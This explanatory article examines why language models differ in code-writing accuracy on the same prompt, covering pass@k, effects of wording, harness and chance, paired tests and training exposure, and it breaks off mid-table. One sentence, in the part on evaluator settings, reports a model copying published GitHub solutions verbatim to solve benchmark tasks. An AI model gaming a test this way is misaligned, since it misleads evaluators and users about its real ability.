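# Why Language Models Given the Same Prompt Write Code of Different Accuracy

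## How to compare language models on the same coding prompt

Large language models are neural networks trained on very large collections of text, including a great deal of public source code. Writing and checking computer programs has become one of their main uses, but models differ in how often their programs are correct, even when given the same prompt (the written request). In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026) gave 699 tasks in the language C to 16 models, which ranged from 135 million to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Every model got the same instructions and one attempt per task. The share of programs that compiled, meaning that standard software could turn them into something runnable, ranged from 2.9% to 92.0%, though a program that compiles may still produce wrong results.

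The strongest recent models differ less in accuracy, at least on ordinary work. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven systems on 642 changes to real software projects, and success rates ranged from 87.2% to 99.4%. On a set of 51 hard tasks, the rates varied more, from 52.9% to 98.0%.

The cause of an accuracy gap between models matters to anyone who uses a single model to write or check code. If a model fails because of how the request was phrased, rephrasing it will help. If it fails because its training data contained nothing like the task, good results on public problems don't reliably predict how well it will do on a company's private code. When two models fail on the same tasks, having one review the other's code catches fewer errors than their separate accuracies would suggest.

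### From a prompt to a score

A language model writes a program one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word, a bracket or a run of spaces. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. The software running the model then picks one token and appends it, usually choosing at random according to these probabilities after a setting called temperature has adjusted them. At a low temperature, the software nearly always picks the most likely tokens, and raising the temperature makes it pick less likely ones more often. The same model can therefore return different programs for the same prompt, which is called run-to-run variation. An early choice, such as sorting a list instead of looping over it, changes the probabilities of everything that follows.

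At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) points out that this hides the uncertainty without removing it, because the output is the same whether that token has a probability of 51% or 99%. Temperature zero also doesn't guarantee identical answers. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how many requests they process together, and a rounding error can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely.

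Evaluators score a model's code by running it against tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems that researchers still use. Each problem gives the opening line of a function and a description of what it should do. A program counts as correct if it passes all the tests for its problem, which average 7.7 per problem. Comparing the program's text with a reference solution would not work, because very different programs can do the same job. Chen and colleagues found that programs certain to be wrong often resembled the reference solution more closely than working ones did.

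Tests can also be faulty. Dan and colleagues call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. By that standard, they had to repair or remove 480 of the 731 tasks in the original SWE-Bench Pro, although about half of those had faults only in the grading software or its environment. In one task, two systems followed the instruction and reported the name "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample". In another, the tests covered only error cases, so a function that always returned "false" passed. Faults like the unstated name can give two models different scores for equally good code, because only the model that happens to match the reference passes.

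The usual summary of such tests is pass@1, the share of tasks on which a model's first answer passes all the tests. Its relative pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of *k* answers passes. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing *n* answers per task, counting the *c* correct ones, and computing

$$\text{pass@}k = \text{average over tasks of } \left[ 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k} \right]$$

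The fraction is the chance that *k* answers picked from the *n* include no correct one. For *k* = 1, the bracket reduces to *c*/*n*, the plain success rate. For larger *k*, the formula avoids the bias of a simpler method, which raises the failure rate to the power *k* and subtracts the result from one. That method's estimates are too low on average when *n* is small. If 3 of 10 answers are correct and *k* is 5, the formula gives 92% and the simpler method gives 83%.

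Pass@1 and pass@100 can differ greatly for the same model. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems that Codex, their 12-billion-parameter model, had chances of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 of solving with a single answer. Pass@1 over these three problems is about 36%. With 100 independent answers, success on the easier two is practically certain and the hardest has a chance of roughly 39%, so pass@100 is about 80%. On all of HumanEval, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one answer and 70.2% with a hundred. The higher figure is achievable in practice only with a way to recognise the correct program among the hundred. A user without tests has no such way, so pass@1 is the relevant measure for that user. The best temperature also depends on the measure. For one of the smaller Codex models, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

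### The parts of a score

Suppose one model answers one task, in one wording, inside one harness, on one run. A harness is the software around a model that lets it edit files, run programs and read the results. Let the score be 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails. It is then possible to write the score as an overall average plus a correction for each circumstance:

$$\text{score} = \mu + \text{model} + \text{wording} + \text{task} + \text{harness} + \text{interactions} + \text{chance}$$

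Messing uses a sum of this form with an added term for temperature, and treats the harness as another variant of the prompt. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of models on medical tasks, gives the harness its own term. For code, a separate term seems better because a harness can do things that wording can't, such as run a compiler.

Here μ is the average over everything tested. The model effect is the part of a difference in accuracy that comes from which model answers, averaged over prompts and tasks. The prompt effect is the part that comes from how the same task is worded, averaged over models. The task term represents difficulty, and it cancels out when two models are compared on the same tasks. An interaction is what remains after the separate effects are accounted for, such as when a prompt helps one model more than another or a kind of task suits one model in particular. This breakdown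 only describes the scores unless every model is run on every task in every wording and harness, preferably several times. Only then does it support conclusions about causes.

Tasks and models interact strongly in Dan and colleagues' results. GLM-5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, run in the same harness, scored 95.6% and 94.9% on the full set, a gap of 0.7 points, but were 25.5 points apart on the hard tasks. Each gap is an average over a particular mix of tasks, so a different mix can give a different gap. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a study of how stable reasoning scores are, likewise found that task difficulty and interactions accounted for most of the variation it could explain, with about 1% due to repetition alone.

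*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the chance term into prediction noise and data noise. Prediction noise comes from drawing a new answer to the same question, and is the run-to-run variation described above. Data noise comes from the choice of test questions. In Wang's example, model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52. Another 100 questions of the same sort would typically change a score by about 5, so a difference of 2 is little evidence that B is better, even if both models always repeat their answers exactly.

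Giving both models the same questions and comparing them question by question removes much of the data noise, because similar models tend to do badly on the same questions. Wang calculates that, for models near 50% accuracy on a test of HumanEval's size, two scores treated as unrelated must differ by 11 points to be significant at the 5% level. Comparing the models question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over many answers per question as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

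The measured effect of a harness depends on whether it is estimated for one model or averaged over many. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, its developer's own harness. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which pooled results from many benchmarks, found that the spread between models was 5.2 times the spread between harnesses. These findings are compatible because the Harbor regression estimates one effect per harness, averaged over all models, so a harness that helps some models and hinders others will show an effect near zero. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found such mixed effects in its tests of coding agents, where the harness affected the pass rate in particular pairings with models and the direction of the effect changed with the model.

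In the second half of their experiment, Kjellberg and colleagues returned the compiler's error messages to each model and allowed up to five attempts. The share of programs that compiled rose for all 16 models, by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points. The gains varied partly because a model that already succeeds 92% of the time can gain at most 8 points.

### A worked example

An invented example with two models and two wordings of the same tasks shows how to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the wording. The figures are pass@1 scores, averaged over enough runs that random variation can be ignored.

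| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Model B | 60% | 74% | 67% |
| Mean | 70% | 72% | 71% |

The overall average μ is 71%. Model A's mean is 75%, so its model effect is +4 points, and model B's is −4, so the average gap between the models is 8 points. Wording 1 has a mean of 70% and wording 2 has a mean of 72%, so their prompt effects are −1 and +1.

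If the effects of model and wording simply added, model A would score 71 + 4 − 1 = 74% under wording 1. It scores 80%, and the 6-point difference is the interaction. The same sum predicts 76% for A under wording 2, 66% for B under wording 1 and 68% for B under wording 2. The actual scores differ from these predictions by −6, −6 and +6 points. So model A does 6 points better than predicted under wording 1, and model B does 6 points better than predicted under wording 2.

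The gap under a given wording is the average gap plus or minus twice the interaction, so A leads by 8 + 12 = 20 points under wording 1, while B leads by 4 points under wording 2 (8 − 12 = −4). Someone who tested only wording 1 would report a large lead for A, and someone who tested only wording 2 would recommend B. Wording matters here even though the prompt effects are only a single point, because it changes which model leads. *MedicalHarness* expresses each part as a share of the squared deviations from the average, and in this example those shares are 30% for the model, 2% for the wording and 68% for the interaction.

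The average depends on which wordings are included. If a third wording is added on which A again scores 70% and B 74%, A's average lead drops from 8 points to 4. Messing therefore treats wordings and tasks as random draws from a larger population but treats the models as fixed, because a buyer chooses which models to compare but wants the result to hold for prompts nobody has written yet. The uncertainty then has to include variation from the choice of wordings, which running the same prompt a thousand times does not reduce.

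Some interactions are artefacts of measuring in percentages, which compress differences near 100, and the compiler experiment probably contains a few. A reversal of order is not such an artefact, because no rescaling that keeps higher scores higher can undo it.

Reversals and near-reversals also occur in real comparisons. *One Battle After Another* (2025) tested how well models follow instructions over a long conversation, with and without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's text) that set out the requirements. Without the system prompt, Gemini 3 Pro's performance fell more than any other model's, while Llama 4's improved by about 2%. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that a single change in a prompt's form that kept its meaning altered the ranking of six models in 63% of cases, mostly on multiple-choice tests.

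Messing reanalysed 22,198 agent trials of 17 models under six harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The interaction between model and harness had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The leaderboard's published error margins, which reflect only reruns of the same tasks, separated 4 of the 16 pairs of adjacently ranked models. When Messing widened the margins to cover the choice of tasks and harness, they separated no pairs.

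### Capability and training exposure

If model A is still better on average over many wordings, tasks and runs, its intrinsic capability cannot be cleanly separated from a bias towards these tasks that it gained in training. An untrained network is a structure filled with random numbers and cannot program at all. A model's skill comes from its architecture (how the network is built), its training data and the computing power its developers used to train it.

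A general-purpose GPT model with 12 billion parameters solved none of the HumanEval problems on a single try. Chen and colleagues trained models from this family further on 159 gigabytes of filtered Python files from GitHub, and the resulting model, Codex, solved 28.8%. More training on correct stand-alone functions, the form HumanEval problems take, raised this to 37.7%. It would be odd to call the first gain bias, since the model had learned to program. The further 8.9 points are harder to classify because they may reflect better programming or practice with short self-contained functions, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

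Training exposure is a more useful term for the amount of a model's training data that resembles the task. It doesn't imply wrongdoing, and it allows for degrees. Contamination is at one extreme, where the training data contains the test problems or close copies. Task familiarity means that the training data includes the same kind of task or answer format, but not the test problems.

Contamination and tuning towards a benchmark without seeing its problems leave different evidence. If a model writes out test problems and their reference solutions that were not in its input, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) counts that as direct evidence of contamination. Tuning produces a high score that falls when someone alters the tasks or writes new ones.

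*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) shows a way to distinguish familiarity with a type of test from memorised questions, although it uses multiple-choice questions and not code. The researchers tested 56 models, some from before November 2023 and some from after, on two question sets, ARC and HellaSwag. In the standard procedure, the evaluator checks which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. Tested this way, newer models had no clear advantage over older ones trained with the same computing power. When the researchers put the same questions in exam format, with all four options listed and a letter to choose, the newer models did much better than the older ones. Memorised questions should have helped in both formats, so the newer models seem to have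 had more practice at multiple choice.

From here on, underlying capability means the differences that remain between models once they have been equally prepared for a task, for example by giving each the same task-specific training before the test. Wang and Heckel (2026) use the same idea in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*. Capability in this sense can come from training data. A model trained on ten times as much good code would probably keep most of its lead after a short course of equal preparation, and that lead would count as capability. The score adjusted for preparation suits a buyer whose tasks will look different from the test. However, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard training for the kind of task in a test as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, and a buyer whose work looks just like the test gets the full benefit of a model's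 familiarity with it, so the unadjusted score may suit that buyer better.

### When the same prompt is not the same treatment

The same prompt can reach different models as different inputs, because a user's text is usually wrapped in a chat template and every model family has its own. A chat template is a set of fixed markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six models with and without their templates, and all six were less accurate with them. Other researchers had run some of the same models with the template on, and both groups could truthfully say they had used the models' ordinary inputs.

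The provider may also add a system prompt that the user never sees. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) varied the date in this prompt across the days of 2024 for nine models and kept all other settings fixed. Between a model's worst and best dates, pass@1 on HumanEval differed by 4.81 points on average and by up to 7.32, which is 12 problems out of 164. Two ordinary days will differ by less, since these are the extremes of a whole year. In the multiple-choice part of the study, no date was good for models in general. On any given day, two models moved in the same direction 51% of the time, about what chance would give. The date's effect is small and differs for every model and test.

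Evaluators choose other settings themselves, often because of cost. Many current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users can set how much. Romanou and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature zero and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so they caution that GPT-5's results are a lower bound. Evaluators can also choose whether a model has internet access. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied published solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and that it solved only 237 of those tasks once they blocked the site.

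Giving every model the same settings would not treat them equally either, because one temperature or harness may suit model A and handicap model B. Dan and colleagues report each result for a combination of model, reasoning setting and harness. Opus 5 at "xhigh" effort in Claude Code solved 99.4% of their tasks, and GPT-6 Astra at "high" effort in Codex (OpenAI's harness, not its 2021 model of the same name) solved 96.9%. The two systems differ in model, effort and harness, so any of these could explain the 2.5-point difference.

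## Rerunning and rewording the same coding task

A difference in accuracy between two models is evidence about the models only if it is larger than the differences that appear when one model answers the same prompt again or gets the same task in other words. Zhou, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models*, measured both of these variations for 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Qwen and DeepSeek. They used the 100 newest free problems from LeetCode, a website of programming puzzles, because newer problems were less likely to be in the models' training data. Each model answered every problem five times under each of two prompt templates, which gave 16,000 programs. The temperature was 0.3 for every model except o4-mini, which doesn't let users set it.

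### Accuracy and stability over five runs

Zhou and colleagues summarise the results with three measures. Accuracy is the share of all answers that pass, which estimates pass@1 with less noise than a single run. Retry-free coverage is the share of problems that a model solves in all five runs. The third measure describes how much the results on individual problems vary. If a model solves problem *i* in a share $p_i$ of its runs, then

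$$\text{variability} = \text{average over problems of } p_i(1-p_i)$$

A problem that the model always solves or always fails contributes zero, and one that it solves in two or three runs out of five contributes 0.24. (The paper's formula has a further factor of 5/4, which corrects for the small number of runs, but the published values are only possible without it.)

Coverage cannot exceed accuracy, and it drops quickly when success is uncertain. A model with a 90% chance of solving a problem solves it five times in a row only 59% of the time. The table gives results for four of the models under the more detailed template. The last column, calculated from the variability, is the standard deviation of a model's score when it answers the same 100 problems again.

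| Model | Accuracy | Retry-free coverage | Variability | Run-to-run standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.2% | 75% | 0.034 | 2.0 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.8% | 36% | 0.070 | 3.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.8% | 43% | 0.034 | 2.0 points |
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.4% | 32% | 0.009 | 1.0 point |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are almost equally accurate, but the number of problems solved in every run was seven higher for Claude. The published totals imply that Gemini solved between 30 and 44 problems in some runs but not others, and Claude between 16 and 20. Which model is more useful depends on whether the user can recognise a correct program. Gemini solved at least 66 problems at least once, while Claude solved at most 63, so a user with good tests and time for retries would do slightly better with Gemini. A user who accepts the first answer can expect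 about the same accuracy from either model, but more consistent results from Claude.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the same kind of reversal with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. Their example is doubtful because they report 47.5% coverage for GPT-4.1, and a share of 100 problems has to be a whole percentage.

Qwen-Turbo's results vary little because it nearly always solves the same third of the problems and fails the rest, so its low variability doesn't make it dependable. Some variability is unavoidable for a model with mid-range accuracy, because there are more problems that it can solve only some of the time. Training a model to reason before it answers doesn't seem to change its variability much. The four reasoning models in the experiment were, on average, no more stable than other models of the same accuracy, although four are too few to rule out a difference.

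Changing the template had little effect. Both templates specify plain Python code that fits a given function signature. The detailed one adds reminders to read the constraints, handle edge cases and return a finished solution. Averaged over the 16 models, accuracy was 62.1% with the detailed template and 61.2% with the minimal one, whereas individual models ranged from about 30% to 86%. When the 32 published accuracies are split up as in the invented example of models A and B, the model accounts for 99.5% of the squared deviations, the interaction for 0.4% and the template for less than 0.1%. These shares depend on the experiment's design, which combined models of very different accuracy with very similar templates.

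### How large a gap chance can produce

Suppose two models each solve about half of 100 problems in a single run. Each score has a standard error (its typical change on another set of problems) of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points, as in Wang's example with true-or-false questions. The standard error of the difference between two unrelated scores is √2 times as large, about 7.1 points. Chance alone produces a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors only 5% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation only for gaps of about 14 points or more. If both models solve about 85% of the problems, the threshold is about 10 points.

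This calculation ignores that both models answered the same problems. Only the problems that one model solves and the other fails help show which is better. If the models are equally good, each of these problems is like the toss of a fair coin. The question is then how uneven the split must be to count as evidence that one model is better.

| Problems that only one model solved | Least lopsided split with p below 0.05 | Gap on 100 problems | p-value |
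|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 10 points | 0.041 |
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 8 points | 0.021 |
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 6 points | 0.031 |

The p-value is the probability of a split at least this lopsided if the models are equally good. This is an exact McNemar test. Like Wang's question-by-question comparison, it is more sensitive than a comparison of averages because differences in difficulty between problems cancel out. The more alike two models are, the fewer problems only one of them solves, and the smaller the gap the test can detect.

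Zhou and colleagues used this test to compare each model's retry-free coverage under the two templates and found no difference significant at the 5% level. The largest change was 6 points, for o4-mini, and the largest among the other 15 models was 4 points, with a p-value of 0.219. A 4-point change gives that p-value only if five problems changed in one direction and one in the other. Comparing the two averages would have given a p-value of about 0.55, so the paired test is better, but six informative problems are still very few. Zhou and colleagues estimate that an experiment of this size would have less than a 20% chance of detecting a real 4-point effect. The templates may therefore have effects too small to detect with 100 problems.

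### Rewording the instructions around a task

Other experiments have changed the surrounding instructions more noticeably. In *COMPASS*, Meaden, Jarosz and colleagues (2025) gave three models 50 problems from programming contests run by Codility, a company that tests programmers. They put one of four instructions before each problem: solve it effectively, pass all test cases, write efficient code, or pass all test cases with efficient code. They measured correctness as the average share of tests that a program passes, which is more lenient than pass@1. The average score ranged from 86.7% to 87.4% across the four instructions, but from 72.2% (Claude Opus 4) to 95.6% (o4-mini-high) across the models.

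The wording affected Claude Opus 4 the most. Its correctness was 70.9% when the instruction stressed efficiency and 73.2% when it stressed correctness. This 2.3-point difference is in the expected direction, but it is about a tenth of the gap between Claude Opus 4 and the other two models. Three prompting strategies also made little difference in an experiment with twelve models. A later section describes that experiment's findings on shared errors.

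*Re-evaluating Code LLM Benchmarks Under Semantic Mutation* (Pan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports larger effects from changes that, despite the title, were meant to preserve the meaning of the prompts. The researchers divided each benchmark's prompt template into parts, such as instructions, section headings and separators, and had GPT-4o alter one part at a time. It could paraphrase a sentence, rename or recapitalize a heading, or replace a line break with another separator. They ran ten open models, with 6.7 to 34 billion parameters, on 100 versions of the template for each of eight tasks. The models predicted the inputs or outputs of short Python functions, wrote tests for existing code, or decided whether a function contained a defect, but they did not write programs from descriptions.

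Small changes in wording sometimes had large effects, and the direction varied between models. In one of the test-writing tasks, replacing "Your test method should begin with:" with "Initiate your test method with:" lowered CodeLlama-13B's score from 78% to 46% but raised Mistral-7B's from 50% to 55%. On 100 problems, the 32-point drop is far beyond the thresholds calculated above, but the five-point rise could easily be chance.

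Pan and colleagues measured how much the template affected the models' rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every template puts the models in the same order and near 0 if the orders have nothing in common. Across all ten models, W was between 0.83 and 0.94 on seven of the eight tasks, so the broad order mostly held. The order was much less stable among related models. On one test-writing task, W fell to 0.49 for the three sizes of CodeLlama, which means some wordings put a smaller version ahead of a larger one.

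The eighth task, defect detection, had a W of only 0.30. The model had to choose between two answers, and the example accuracies Pan and colleagues report are between 42% and 58%, close to what guessing would give. If all the models are close to guessing, they have no real ranking for the wording to change. This task is also more like reviewing code than writing it, and a later section covers how prompts affect reviewing.

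### Leaving information out of the task

The task itself stayed complete in all these experiments. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) changed the task description and sometimes removed part of it. They compared HumanEval with the latest 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection drawn from programming contests. A typical HumanEval description is 231 characters long. A LiveCodeBench problem has a full description, a list of constraints, the required input and output formats, and several worked examples.

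For each problem, GPT-5-mini wrote up to three altered versions. One left out a single requirement, another replaced precise terms and names with vaguer ones, and the third contained typing and formatting errors. Ten models then answered the original and each altered version once at temperature zero. The table shows the average change in pass@1, in percentage points.

| Change to the prompt | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
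|---|---|---|
| One requirement deleted | −11.8 | −0.9 |
| Vaguer terms and names | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| Typing and formatting errors | −1.5 | −0.4 |

Akli and colleagues attribute the contrast to redundancy. A contest problem repeats much of its information, so the model can use one part to recover details missing from another. One LiveCodeBench problem asks for the smallest possible sum of *n* distinct positive integers, no two of which add up to *k*. The altered version omits the condition that the numbers are distinct and positive. Taken literally, it has no answer, because negative numbers could make the sum arbitrarily small. But the examples still give 18 as the answer for *n* = 5 and *k* = 4, which is 1 + 2 + 4 + 5 + 6, and a model can infer the missing condition from that. A requirement deleted from a HumanEval prompt is less likely to appear elsewhere in it.

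The researchers also measured attention, the weights that determine how strongly each part of the input influences the model's next token. On LiveCodeBench, 30% to 50% of the attention in the last layer went to the input and output formats and the examples, which usually remained intact. On HumanEval, 60% to 86% went to the description. This fits the redundancy account, but attention in one layer only roughly indicates what a model relies on.

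Deleting a requirement lowered the models' scores less on LiveCodeBench than on HumanEval, perhaps partly because they started lower. Their average pass@1 was 24% on LiveCodeBench and 73% on HumanEval. But they also lost a smaller share of their successes on LiveCodeBench, about 4% compared with about 16%, so the lower starting scores can't explain the whole difference. The drop on LiveCodeBench also wasn't small for every model, since GPT-5-mini, the strongest of the ten there, lost 4.0 points.

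When a requirement was missing, Claude Sonnet 4 failed 19 HumanEval problems that it had solved before and solved 3 that it had failed (paired test, p < 0.001). On LiveCodeBench, it newly failed 69 problems and newly solved 54 (p ≈ 0.2). The average change on LiveCodeBench was near zero because most of these 123 changes cancelled out.

Akli and colleagues think that many of the gains arose because the original wording had misled the models. In one problem, the task is to find the shortest journey that visits every city in a road network. The correct answer is twice the total length of the roads minus the longest path from the starting city. One model's original program subtracted the longest single road instead. When the prompt no longer included the upper limit on road lengths, the model wrote a correct program. The researchers suggest that the limit, together with a warning about large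 numbers in the example, had led the model to the wrong formula.

The counts don't support this as a general explanation. Across the ten models, deleting a requirement turned 294 failures on LiveCodeBench into successes. Typing and formatting errors, which removed no misleading information, did so 296 times, a figure obtained by subtracting the published counts for the other two changes from the overall total. Akli and colleagues also point to 27 tasks on which at least two models gained from a deleted requirement, but about 31 would be expected if each model's gains fell on the tasks at random. For vaguer wording, they found 69 such tasks, compared with about 58 expected by chance.

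Almost any change to a prompt seems to act partly like another run, in which the model may either solve or fail a problem at the edge of its ability. *Code Roulette* (Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues, 2026) compared the structure of programs that four models wrote for original and altered prompts, but didn't test whether the programs worked. On tasks the researchers had invented, even unchanged prompts at temperature zero produced programs with an average structural similarity of only about 0.7, where 1 means identical. Altering 10% of the prompt brought the similarity below 0.5. The changes had the least effect on old LeetCode problems, which were probably in the models' training data.

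### How much of the variation comes from wording

Romanou and colleagues, whose Brittlebench study found that single changes to a prompt often alter rankings, also estimated what share of a model's varying results comes from the wording. They gave each model many versions of every question, with changes such as typing errors, added quotation marks or paraphrases, and recorded each answer as 1 if correct and 0 if not. The variance of these results has two parts:

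$$\text{total variance} = \underbrace{\text{variance of the questions' average scores}}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{\text{average variance within a question}}_{\text{wording}}$$

If a model answers one question correctly in all four wordings and another in two of four, the total variance of its scores is 0.1875. The questions' average scores, 1 and 0.5, have a variance of 0.0625. The variance within the first question is 0 and within the second 0.25, for an average of 0.125. Wording would then account for two thirds of the total variance.

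In the actual results, which come mostly from multiple-choice tests, this share was roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. It is a share of each model's own variance, not of the gap between two models. A large share can also go with a small effect, because a model that gets 96% of its answers right has little variance to divide.

The wording share is an upper bound because Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once. In the example, two versions of the second question might be easier for the model than the other two, or the model might answer the question correctly half the time in any wording. A single run per version can't distinguish these cases.

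The repeated runs on LeetCode give an idea of how much chance could contribute. If the five reruns had used five different versions of the prompt, Romanou and colleagues' method would have attributed to wording a share equal to each model's variability divided by its total variance. That share is 28% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 13% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4% for Qwen-Turbo, although the wording never changed. These figures don't apply directly to Brittlebench, where the models mostly answered multiple-choice questions and Claude Opus 4.5 ran at temperature zero.

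*ReasonBENCH* kept the wording fixed and ran each of 12 models up to 30 times on six kinds of task, including HumanEval. Repetition accounted for 0.6% of the variance in this comparison of models and 1.2% in a second comparison, of ten strategies for using one model. These percentages reflect how much better or worse one whole run is than another, so they can be small even when many individual results change. For example, if a model has an independent 50% chance of solving each of 100 problems, about half of its individual results will change between two runs, while its total stays close to 50. Changes of this kind mostly end up in the variance that the analysis leaves unexplained, which was 26.7% for models and 24.8% for strategies.

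Even small variation between runs can change which model wins a close comparison. On questions that required combining facts from several documents, o4-mini scored higher than Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88% of head-to-head runs, so about one in eight single-run comparisons would not have put o4-mini ahead. Lowering the temperature to zero didn't reliably narrow the spread of scores in *ReasonBENCH*'s tests with GPT-4.1 Nano.

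Brittlebench can't show how much of the variation it attributes to wording is chance, and *ReasonBENCH* doesn't test how other wordings would change its results. Separating the effect of wording from chance requires running each of several wordings several times. Pan and colleagues did this for one of their tasks, predicting the output of a function, with five repetitions at each of five temperatures. The prompt template had a statistically significant effect on all ten models, even at high temperatures, although temperature had a much larger effect. Wording therefore affects results on that task beyond chance, but there is no comparable estimate for writing programs with current models.

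### When "prompt" means a different exercise

Some studies use "prompt" to mean the programming exercise, which can make wording appear far more important than it is. In *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, Egli and Balebako (2026) gave five OpenAI models 13 exercises and asked for 60 solutions to each. They then fitted a statistical model that used the language model and the "prompt ID", which identifies the exercise, to predict whether a solution was correct. Leaving out the prompt ID increased deviance, a measure of prediction error, by 1,694, while leaving out the language model increased it by 398.

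The prompt ID identified one of 13 exercises, each with a single wording, so the result reflects differences in difficulty between exercises, which is the task term in the breakdown of a score. It does not measure the effect of rephrasing. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because 13 exercises give the statistical model more freedom to fit the data than five language models do. Per degree of freedom, the figures are 141 for exercises and 99 for language models.

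### Whether a shared prompt favours some models

One objection to comparing models on the same prompt is that the prompt may suit some of them better. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that this happens. For each pair of models, they compared one model's ten best templates with the other's. The overlap, measured as the number of templates on both lists divided by the number on either, averaged between 0.05 and 0.12 depending on the task. Two lists of ten drawn at random from 100 templates would have an overlap of about 0.05. So a template among the best for one model is only slightly more likely than any other to be among the best for another. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because most of the tasks had only 100 problems and chance affects which templates rank highest.

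This doesn't mean that a shared prompt usually gives the wrong ranking. No instruction in *COMPASS* brought Claude Opus 4 close to the other two models, and the order of Pan and colleagues' ten models stayed mostly the same across 100 templates. The objection matters more for models with similar accuracy. In the LeetCode experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash was 1.0 point more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the detailed template and 3.2 points less accurate with the minimal one. This reversal is only weak evidence that the templates affect the two models differently. The 4.2-point change is about twice its standard error, but with 120 possible pairs of models, a few changes of that size will occur by chance.

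A shared prompt can hurt accuracy more when it leaves the form of the answer unclear. In Egli and Balebako's experiment, GPT-4.1 solved nearly all the tasks, while the newer GPT-5 models were less consistent. Many of the failed programs looked for an input file that didn't exist or waited for someone to type the input, and some answers described the solution in words without including a program. Egli and Balebako suggest that models may need explicit instructions where a person would understand what to do. Similarly, in *ReasonBENCH*, the average score of GPT-4.1 Nano when it answered directly rose from 0.11 to 0.31 after the researchers clarified the answer format and improved the software that extracts the answers. Gaps caused by such misunderstandings affect a user who writes the same prompt, but a sentence or two of instruction may remove them.

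One remedy is to average each model's results over many wordings. This suits a buyer whose staff will write their own prompts, if the test wordings resemble theirs. An average over a hundred variants with stray quotation marks is of little use to a company whose programmers write clear requests but forget to mention constraints. Every model should also get the same wordings, so that the comparison stays paired.

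The other remedy is to let each model use its best wording, which suits a buyer who will tune the prompt for one model. But the highest of many scores is partly due to luck. If someone tried 100 equally good wordings once each on the same 100 problems, chance alone would put the best score about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. With the run-to-run figures from the LeetCode experiment, that is about 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2.5 for Qwen-Turbo. The method therefore favours models whose scores vary more between runs. To avoid this, the evaluator can try the same number of wordings for each model, choose the best on one set of problems and compare the models on another.

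## The same problems in familiar and unfamiliar programming languages

In most of the experiments so far, rewording or repeating a prompt changed scores by a few points, while scores often differed by tens of points between models. How much similar code a model saw in training might explain more of that gap. One way to study this is to pose the same problem in different programming languages, because the amount of public code varies enormously between them. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) reports that in July 2025 the code-sharing site GitHub had 21.5 million public repositories (project folders) in Python, but only 22,200 in the older language Racket and 400 in MoonBit, a new language.

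### Eighty problems in seven languages

EsoLang-Bench, a test from 2026, takes this idea to an extreme. It has 80 short problems, 20 at each of four levels of difficulty. An easy problem is to add two integers, a medium one is to shift every letter of a text by three places, and a hard one is to check whether parentheses balance. The top level includes the Josephus problem, in which people standing in a circle drop out one by one and the program has to name the survivor. A program must give exactly the right output on six tests, which are not in the prompt.

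The models solve these problems in Python, JavaScript and five esoteric languages. People invented the esoteric languages as puzzles or jokes, and hardly anyone uses them for practical software. In principle, all five can express any computation that Python can.

| Language | How it works | Repositories on GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands move along a row of memory cells and change them | 2,028 |
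| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning | 125 |
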